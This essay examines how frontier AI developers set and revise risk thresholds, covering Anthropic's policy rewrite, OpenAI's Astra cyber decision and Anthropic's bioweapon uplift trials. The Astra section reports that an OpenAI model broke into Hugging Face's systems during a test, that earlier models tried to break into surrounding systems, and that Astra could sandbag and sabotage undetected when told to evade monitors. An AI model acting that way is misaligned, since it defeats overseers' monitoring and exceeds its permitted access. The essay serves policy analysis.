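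These scores measure documents, so a company that acted carefully but wrote little would score badly. They also assume that AI developers should manage risk as older industries do, although those industries have accident records. But it is easy to confirm that the three largest companies' policies don't define a risk tolerance. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Google requires an "acceptable" level of risk, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that disaster will not become significantly more likely. Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether any of these conditions had been met.

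### Anthropic's rewrite and Google's warning levels

Anthropic's first policy contained more fixed numbers than the current one. It called for a safety buffer, so that a model would stay below a threshold even if its effective compute, which counts both hardware and better methods, grew sixfold. Anthropic dropped the number after finding in 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its methods could not give confident predictions of this kind. It also downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, so that reaching it would lead to more testing instead of stricter safeguards. The company said it had included the threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the danger.

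Thresholds defined in words also proved hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower research threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

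The old policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also doubted that one company could meet the strictest security standards without government help. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of tying a fixed list of safeguards to each future level. In each report, it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

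When Anthropic crosses the research threshold, it must obtain an outside review if its risk report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The threshold requires a delay in development only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

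GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, considered it better on balance for Anthropic to be honest about constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). GovAI thought that whether the change did good overall would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

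These judgments are compatible. A promise to stop unilaterally may have been unrealistic, and people may still have been entitled to rely on it. Risk reports suit ambiguous evidence better than a yes-or-no test because they can explain what is uncertain and how much it matters, but they don't commit the company to any particular action. Anthropic says that treating safeguards as launch requirements under the old policy pushed it to develop stronger ones. The new policy relies on public goals to have a similar effect, with no automatic penalty for missing them.

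Google DeepMind responded to the same difficulty in April 2026 by adding thresholds called "tracked capability levels", which cover significant risks that appear before a critical level. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to AI research and misalignment. A model that reaches one goes through a proportionate version of the full assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, explains that the update also raised the security standard for misuse risks. An early trigger is useful when nobody can tell exactly where the dangerous level is, since a false positive leads only to more work, but it does not help with the harder decision about when the remaining risk is acceptable.

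### Astra and the Critical cyber level

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was evaluating, had reached the Critical level of its framework. A different, unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while taking a test of hacking ability.

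At the Critical level, the framework says OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would be adequate for a model at that level. The 2025 document left those standards for later, so nobody outside the company could look up what Astra would need.

OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended its automated monitoring to all uses of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber risks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The company's largest planned reinforcement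 learning run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored work.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

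Astra's successes against a few difficult targets are strong evidence of dangerous ability, but they don't by themselves show that it met the Critical threshold. One of the framework's two tests requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", without defining "many", so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could do the same to many other targets. OpenAI was probably right to treat Astra as Critical, since doing so with a less capable model would have wasted some time and money, while the opposite mistake could have contributed to a disaster.

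The August announcement applied the same reasoning, which resembles guarded acceptance in OIML's guide because OpenAI tightened its safeguards while it was still unsure. But "cannot rule out" covers a wide range of probabilities. Even if the cost rule called for action at 5 percent, a company that waited until 40 percent could use the same words.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. It judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and gave several results in support:

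| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (previous model) | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed cyber requests designed to get around its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

These are large improvements, but the framework has no pass mark to compare them with. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including filters outside the model and bans on suspicious users. OpenAI gave no estimate of the overall risk, which depends on how all the protections work together.

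OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI later cautioned that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings.

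Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how one reads "halt". On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August until the standards were ready. OpenAI continued some training and evaluation under tighter controls, and linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident as well as to Astra. The company could answer that it had not yet determined on 7 August that Astra was Critical, and that it had adequate safeguards in place by 1 September. Both readings fit the text. The clause did affect OpenAI's actions, as the company delayed a valuable product and accepted higher costs. But OpenAI decided what a Critical model needed only after it had one, and then decided that the model met the requirement.

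Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework now that models were reaching its highest levels. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be difficult to make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

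### Who should be able to move the lines

Each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its models against them and can change them, which gives it an opportunity to favour its own products at every step. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, and some changes loosened it. For example, a model no longer crosses the research threshold just by being able to do the work of one entry-level researcher. Google may accept a risk partly because competitors' models already pose it, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

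Outsiders also know little about the people who make the measurements. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Defenders of flexible thresholds reply that permanent thresholds set with little knowledge would be worse. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models mostly answered questions in a chat window. By 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. A company that kept every early threshold would have spent effort on a sixfold buffer it could not measure. The 10²⁶ compute threshold, for example, went out of date as training became more efficient. Some revisions, such as Google's warning levels, have also made the policies stricter.

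The reply justifies revising thresholds, but not leaving every revision to the company whose model is about to cross one. With the Maestro implant, the FDA turned to a new standard after the device had missed the old one. AI developers are in a more awkward position because they also sell the product. If a developer changes a threshold when its model is close to it, the reason might be better knowledge or commercial pressure, and the published explanation may look the same either way.

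Developers have ways to keep most of the flexibility. A developer could apply a stricter threshold immediately but a looser one only to models whose training begins after it announces the change. It could publish the safeguards for its next level before any model is near that level, which would have avoided much of the uncertainty over Astra. Outside evaluators, rather than the developer, could decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, just as California does not let law schools decide which of their graduates pass the bar exam. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement would probably have third parties judge which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. Its current policy requires outside review only in limited circumstances, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether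 the risk assessment is adequate.

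## The bioweapons planning trial behind Claude Opus 4's safeguards

Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons applies to a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, which leaves open how much help is significant. The company tried to define this with the 5× figure it used when it tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Opus 4 fell well short of that figure, but Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

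### The trial and its two cut-offs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 describes the trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

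Uplift is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 5× or more, or a raw gain of at least 0.8 (presumably 80 percentage points), would create significant additional risk. An uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic did not say how it would judge results in between.

| Group | Average score | Uplift | Raw gain |
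|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | | |
| With Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70× | 17 points |
| With Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53× | 38 points |

Every participant also made critical failures.

Few other developers had published comparable trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven companies to have reported one, but *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) also mentions one for Meta's Llama 3.

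### Why 2.53× was not low enough

Opus 4's result was on the acceptable side of both cut-offs, but Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close" that the company could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards. Anthropic did rule out that need for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic explained that its policy required stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. A score just under the limit, from a group of at most ten people, was weak evidence that Opus 4 was far enough below it.

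Other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but also made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Opus 4 scored above Anthropic's danger cut-off on one automated virology task and well below it on a set of knowledge questions.

Since its previous model, Anthropic had expected to face this decision, and it had already prepared the safeguards. Using them early gave the company a chance to improve them before they were essential, and it could remove them if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

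A written plan is also a poor substitute for a real attempt, which requires materials, persistence and practical skill. Anthropic acknowledged this but used a similar cut-off for the trial "to be conservative". That choice is conservative only if a model helps people less in a laboratory than on paper. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot study in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. There was no uplift in the study, but both groups did surprisingly well, so practical skill may be less of a barrier than many people think.

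A ratio of rubric scores also differs from a ratio of success rates. Suppose a harmless project has three independent steps, and the score is the chance of getting each one right. If the score rises 2.5-fold, from 25 to 63 percent, the chance of completing the project rises sixteenfold, from 1.6 to 25 percent. But if both groups make a mistake that ruins the project, the model adds nothing to their chance of success. Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in a test translates into the real world, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

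### A cut-off above a perfect score

In their critique for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg could not tell whether the 5× figure was possible to reach. The control group scored 25 percent, so five times that would be 125 percent, and Anthropic had not published the rubric or stated the range of possible scores.

If scores stop at 100 percent, the alternative cut-off was out of reach too, since a gain of 80 points would have required 105 percent. Even a perfect plan from everyone who used Opus 4 would have produced an uplift of only 4×. The score needed to reach each cut-off depends on how well the control group does:

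| Control group's score | Score for 2.8× | Score for 5× | Score for a gain of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% (actual) | 70% | 125% | 105% |
| 40% | 112% | 200% | 120% |

When the control group scores 20 percent, both danger cut-offs fall at a score of 100 percent for the model's users. Anthropic may have had a baseline of about 20 percent in mind, but the card does not confirm this inference from the arithmetic. With a 10 percent baseline, the two cut-offs would be 40 points apart.

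Opus 4's result was just below the 2.8× cut-off. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 2.86×. That three-point difference could easily come from the choice of participants.

Taking the ± figures at their extremes, the ratio could be as low as 50/38, or 1.3, and as high as 76/12, or 6.3. That range includes both cut-offs, though it is unlikely that both averages were off by so much in opposite directions. Anthropic's account of the trial does not specify what the ± figures measure, which makes a large difference to the confidence interval. With nine people in each group, the approximate results are:

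| If ±13 is | 95 percent interval for Opus 4's uplift |
|---|---|
| The spread of individual scores (standard deviation) | 1.7× to 3.6× |
| A 95 percent interval for each average | 1.4× to 4.4× |
| The standard error of each average | 0.8× to 7.5× |

All three intervals include 2.8×, so the trial could not show that Opus 4 was below it. Only the last includes 5×.

The ratio also depends on the scoring rubric. According to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1× for that model. Under the rubric Deloitte used for Opus 4, the figure fell to 1.53×. Opus 4's ratio would have been about 3.5× if the old rubric had raised it by the same proportion.

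Anthropic attributes 5× and 2.8× to an analysis of threats, which suggests it derived the numbers. But the card leaves out that analysis, so readers cannot repeat it. In the previous section's invented example, 5× would be the right limit if there were about 2.5 serious attempts a year, and 2.8× if there were between five and six. Anthropic had a good reason to keep some details of its threat analysis secret, and it shared its full assessment with outside testing partners. Ho and Berg accepted that concern, but pointed out that the range of possible scores is unlikely to help an attacker.

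They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying the safeguards. The tests did not provide strong evidence that Opus 4 could enable an amateur to make a bioweapon, but did not rule it out.

### Where the card's other cut-offs came from

Anthropic used several other numerical cut-offs in its biological tests of Opus 4:

| Test | Cut-off | Origin | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% correct | Average score of human experts | Above |
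| 33 questions about bioweapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% (27 questions) | Expert answers and a round percentage | 17 questions |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out danger, above 80% indicates it, and anything between needs more testing | Not explained | 83% and 72% |

The first two cut-offs both compare a model with experts, but the second is much stricter. A model only has to equal the average expert on the virology questions, whereas on the bioweapons questions it has to do at least as well as experts four times out of five, which many experts could not do against their own colleagues. Neither comparison measures how much a model would help an attacker.

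The 22.1 percent cut-off had already stopped distinguishing new models from one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed it too, and Anthropic had released that model under its ordinary safeguards. A cut-off in a programming test had the same problem, and Anthropic no longer considered it valid for ruling out danger.

The range from 50 to 80 percent suits uncertain evidence better, because a result within it leads to more testing instead of a forced verdict. But Opus 4's result was above 80 percent on one task and within the range on the other, and Anthropic gave no rule for combining the two results.

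Anthropic set no pass mark for a test of unusual biological problem-solving because it did not know where to put one. It compared Opus 4 with the previous model and treated similar scores as weak reassurance. But it warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which models cross an important threshold unnoticed because the changes are gradual.

### Critical failures and expert ratings

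By April 2026, when Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it had largely stopped describing tests as ruling danger in or out. Instead, it set "benchmarks of notable capability", which count as evidence towards an overall judgment about the policy's two weapons thresholds, one for known weapons and one for new ones.

In one trial, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus that scientists had already described. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if people using the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures, or 10 percent of the 18.

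| Model | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

This metric avoids the problem of an unreachable ratio, and outsiders can work out what its cut-off means. If each critical failure occurred independently 10 percent of the time, about 15 percent of protocols would have none. At Mythos Preview's average, fewer than 1 percent would. But Anthropic did not explain why it chose 10 percent. The share of protocols with no critical failures would also be more informative than the average; the best protocol in the trial had two.

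Anthropic also asked more than a dozen experts to rate the help they received from 0 to 4, where 4 meant help comparable to a world-leading specialist's. A median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of ability with known weapons. The threshold for new weapons would require a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three. The median was exactly 2, and nobody gave a 4.

The new-weapons threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met it because they made such teams more productive. It considered Mythos Preview below the threshold because the model could not provide anything like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and wrote that it would probably revise the wording.

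By June, Anthropic had revised the threshold to cover only models that could replace scarce experts. This was closer to an earlier version of the policy, so Anthropic had not invented a standard to clear its latest model. But it made the revision after its models had met the threshold it replaced.

### Mythos 5 near the border

Anthropic released its next major model in June 2026 in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. By then Anthropic treated models of this class as having crossed the known-weapons threshold unless there was compelling evidence that they had not. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the new-weapons threshold but was "near the border".

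The strongest evidence that a threshold had been crossed came from a harmless exercise about protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked for 16 hours with an expert in using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

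However, Mythos 5 rarely produced original ideas, tended to accept flawed plans and recovered badly from its own mistakes. In a separate trial, five teams of three wrote plans for a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

Anthropic decided that the threshold had not been crossed, but it still added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research, and planned a programme to give vetted researchers access. It rated the risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any previous model. It also thought that a determined attempt by a highly capable state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's unfiltered abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

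Anthropic reached the same two verdicts for Claude Opus 5 in July and again for Mythos 5.1, which it placed under the same extra restrictions as Mythos 5. In a repeat of the crop exercise with five teams, the specialists did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell their work from the non-specialists'. Anthropic has since released another version, which its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes.

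The old cut-offs of 80 and 22.1 percent were still in use for Mythos 5.1, which scored 81 and 87 percent on the two long tasks and 58 percent on the virology questions. By then, the cut-offs had little influence. When Mythos 5 scored 77 percent on one of the long tasks, Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that omitted details the rubric rewarded, and did not treat it as a sign of lower risk.

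The judgments now depend heavily on a few people. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably does not cross the new-weapons threshold. But it notes that the expert tests may have involved fewer than ten people, only three of them on chemical weapons, and it criticises Anthropic for not reporting any independent check of its conclusion.

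### Caution and the complaint about it

The cost rule supports acting before a model has clearly crossed a threshold. If Anthropic thought there was a 20 percent chance that Opus 4 had crossed it, the stricter safeguards were worthwhile as long as wrongly omitting them was more than four times as bad as applying them unnecessarily. Unnecessary safeguards use some computing power and block some legitimate questions, while a pandemic could kill millions of people, so applying them would be right even at a much lower probability.

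As the restrictions grew, they caused more problems for legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused Fable 5 to hand users over to a weaker model. Many of those users would have been students, doctors or researchers with harmless questions. A developer that adds restrictions whenever it is uncertain should therefore measure how many legitimate users they affect.

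Another complaint is that the published cut-off had little effect on the decision. Someone who knew in May 2025 that the cut-off was 2.8× and the result 2.53× would have predicted the wrong decision. If uplift alone had determined the outcome, the real cut-off would have been somewhere between Sonnet 4's 1.70× and Opus 4's 2.53×. Anthropic also considered other evidence, which is reasonable, but it meant that nobody could predict the company's decision from the trial's cut-off alone.

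Anthropic used its discretion to be stricter than its number required, which is much less worrying than being more lenient. The number was still useful, because with it outsiders could see that the company had been stricter, and Ho and Berg could find the problem with 5×. But a company can also use its discretion to favour its product. Anthropic chose to add the extra biology filters to Fable 5 even though the model had not crossed the new-weapons threshold, so it could presumably weaken them without changing any decision about whether the model had crossed it.

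Safeguards also may not cover everyone once they are applied. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters in its August 2026 risk report. A more accurate capability threshold would not have prevented the gap.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

A proposal made after the Mythos 5 decision would keep the two weapons thresholds as firm limits and add warning levels between them. Its reasoning is that nobody can ethically test whether a model enables someone to build and use a weapon, so developers test parts of the process. They need evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but one missing step is enough to conclude that it has not. Even an honest developer will therefore tend to decide that its model is still below the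 threshold.

Each warning level would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long a task takes with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. The developer would announce the levels and the matching safeguards before testing. For example, it could promise to restrict advanced biology questions if non-specialists using the model did as well as specialists on a harmless task. Mythos 5 would probably have reached that level, and its developer would then have applied the filters under an existing rule instead of deciding after seeing the results. Google's tracked capability levels work similarly.

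The numbers used for warning levels would still need to be justified. Somebody would have to decide how much faster a task must become, or how few corrections are enough, and a developer could set the levels so that its next model would pass. But a rough number would do less harm in a warning level than in a final threshold.

The tests would also need more teams before a developer could usefully choose an exact cut-off for safeguards. If all six teams in the Mythos 5 crop exercise had been equally good, non-specialists would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. With so few teams, the exercise could not distinguish a model that fully replaces specialist knowledge from one that leaves specialists with a modest advantage.
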